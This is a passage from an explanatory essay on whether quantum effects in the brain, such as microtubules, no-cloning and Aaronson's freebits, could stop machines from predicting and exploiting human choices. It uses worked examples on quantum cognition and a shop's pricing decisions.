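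Some further evidence suggests that microtubules matter. According to Ma and Wang, a later study in mice broadly reproduced the effect with different drugs. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that did the rat experiment, presents the mouse study as a dramatic confirmation. The evidence from people is weaker. In a study of breast cancer surgery that Khan and colleagues describe, patients who had received chemotherapy that stabilises microtubules needed more opioid painkillers, and their blood pressure rose more at the first cut. But their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly from other patients'.

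Even if the drug does delay anaesthesia, the delay need not involve quantum physics. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, so a drug that changes microtubules might affect signals between neurons through ordinary chemistry. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with such explanations. They also cite a more direct test of quantum physics, in which mice were anaesthetised less strongly by forms of xenon whose nuclei have a quantum property called spin than by forms without it. Spin normally has little influence on chemistry, so this suggests that anaesthesia may involve quantum physics, but not that it involves microtubules in particular.

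Ma and Wang call for larger experiments in independent laboratories, with predictions registered in advance. They also want researchers to measure microtubule signals and brain activity together in animals that are awake and then anaesthetised. Such experiments could show that the brain uses quantum effects, but not that it does anything non-computable.

### Computing quantum effects

An ordinary computer can calculate the effects of quantum physics as we know it, but the calculation may be extremely slow. Describing 50 particles that each have two possible states can take 2^50 numbers, or about 10^15. For 300 particles it can take about 2 × 10^90, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on large superpositions of this kind, no ordinary computer could simulate a brain exactly in a reasonable time.

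A quantum computer could avoid this growth by using quantum states to represent quantum states. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that such a machine could efficiently simulate systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, which covers much of physics. So even if the brain were a quantum computer, engineers might emulate it with another one. An ordinary computer could also compute anything a quantum computer can, given enough time and memory.

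Penrose's objection therefore needs physics that nobody has discovered. Aaronson thinks Penrose's best evidence for such physics is a theorem that no program can decide, for every pair of four-dimensional shapes, whether one can be smoothly deformed into the other. Some proposed theories of quantum gravity involve adding up contributions from all such shapes. This falls far short of showing that nature solves such problems, let alone that neurons do. Aaronson sees no reason to believe it, and notes that for centuries physicists have found laws that a computer can simulate.

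A machine that learns from behaviour doesn't have to simulate the brain. Centaur predicted people's choices without representing their neurons, and a quantum process in those neurons would have made no difference to how it learned.

### Quantum cognition

Some psychologists use "quantum" models of thought, which borrow the mathematics of quantum probability but have nothing to do with microtubules. The mathematics is useful because it can describe how the order of questions affects people's answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans said that Bill Clinton was honest when asked about him first, and 57% said so when asked about Al Gore first.

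The simplest of these models represents a person's state of mind as an arrow on a flat page. Each question has an arrow for "yes" and another at right angles to it for "no". The probability that the person answers yes is the squared cosine of the angle between her arrow and the "yes" arrow. After she answers, her arrow points along the answer she gave.

Suppose her arrow is at 0°, "yes" to question A is at 30° and "yes" to question B is at 60°. If the pollster asks B first, she says yes with probability cos² 60° = 0.25. If he asks A first, she says yes with probability 0.75. If she says yes, her arrow moves to 30°, and she then says yes to B with probability 0.75. If she says no, her arrow moves to 120°, and she then says yes to B with probability 0.25. Her total probability of saying yes to B is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.63.

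Anyone can do this on a pocket calculator. If the model fits people's answers, it describes how one question affects the next and implies nothing about superpositions in the brain. That effect would be another regularity for a machine to learn, so it doesn't count against premise 2.

### States that nobody can copy

The physicist Niels Bohr suggested in 1932 that we would kill an animal if we tried to find out what every atom in its organs was doing. Aaronson thinks a theorem about copying gives this idea stronger support.

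The simplest quantum system, called a qubit, can be in state 0, state 1, or a superposition a(0) + b(1). If we measure it, we get 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b² (taking a and b to be real numbers). The measurement gives us only one answer, and the information about a and b is lost.

Suppose a machine could copy any qubit. It would have to turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum physics is linear, which means that the machine must act on each part of a superposition separately and add the results:

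a(0) + b(1) becomes a(00) + b(11)

But two genuine copies would be in the state

a²(00) + ab(01) + ab(10) + b²(11)

These are the same only if a or b is zero. If a² and b² are both 0.5, for instance, measurements on two genuine copies would agree only half the time, while measurements on the machine's output would always agree. So no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

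The quantum objection may not matter for people. Nobody needs the quantum state of a computer's memory to copy what is stored there, and the same might be true of a brain. Even if quantum events influence the brain, they may only add randomness. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can state the probability very precisely. Similarly, a machine that knew the right probabilities for Tomas would have everything premise 3 requires.

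Aaronson therefore asks whether some choices might not even have probabilities that an outsider could know. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Aaronson suggests that it could come from the state of the universe at the Big Bang, for which we know no law or probabilities. Some qubits, which he calls freebits, might have carried part of that state to the present without leaving any record that we could read. If a freebit influenced a choice, a predictor couldn't calculate the freebit's state from the past or measure it without disturbing it.

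For this to happen, there must first be freebits. Suppose a beam of light varies in a way we can't explain. If it comes from a laser in the next room, we can examine the laser and predict the light, so the light contains no freebits. Aaronson considers the faint radiation left over from the early universe as a possible source, but sees two problems. The radiation dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so something earlier might account for its state. Also, someone in a deep mine would be shielded from the radiation, and so would presumably be predictable while there.

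The brain must also amplify the effect of a freebit. A single particle of light might shift a few molecules near a channel in a neuron's membrane, the channel might open, and the neuron might fire and set off others. This would have to happen quickly enough to affect a decision, and without other visible effects that would let a predictor work out what the particle had done. Neuroscientists don't know whether this happens. Aaronson is himself sceptical of the whole picture and offers it as something future experiments could refute.

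### Predicting choices without exact probabilities

Scriven's argument is about people who want to defeat predictions, but if Aaronson's picture were true, someone influenced by freebits could be unpredictable without even knowing or caring about the prediction. Aaronson's picture would also rule out an exact copy of a particular person. But Aaronson says it would not stop a computer from passing Turing's test, and that a digital imitation of someone might still fool that person's closest friends and relatives for decades, even if its responses eventually diverged from that person's.

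Whether freebits would stop an exploiter depends on how strongly they affected choices. Suppose that because of them, the shop knows only that the probability of Tomas accepting the wine is between 0.25 and 0.35. At a profit of £4, offering the wine is worth between £1.00 and £1.40 to the shop. Offering the cake is worth £0.90, so the shop should still offer the wine. If the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, offering the wine would be worth anything from nothing to £4, and the shop would have no good reason to prefer either offer. Premise 3 would then be false for that choice.

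The evidence from trained models counts against such a large effect, at least in simple games. The models learned regularities from some players and used them to predict others, which would have been difficult if untraceable details had often decided what people did. Such details may have decided a few of the choices the models got wrong, but nobody can distinguish those from ordinary chance.

Freebits might still occasionally determine a choice, perhaps when someone is evenly torn between two jobs. If they determined one choice in a hundred, they could change the share of customers who accept an offer by at most one percentage point. They would matter more to a blackmailer with one victim than to a shop with a million customers.
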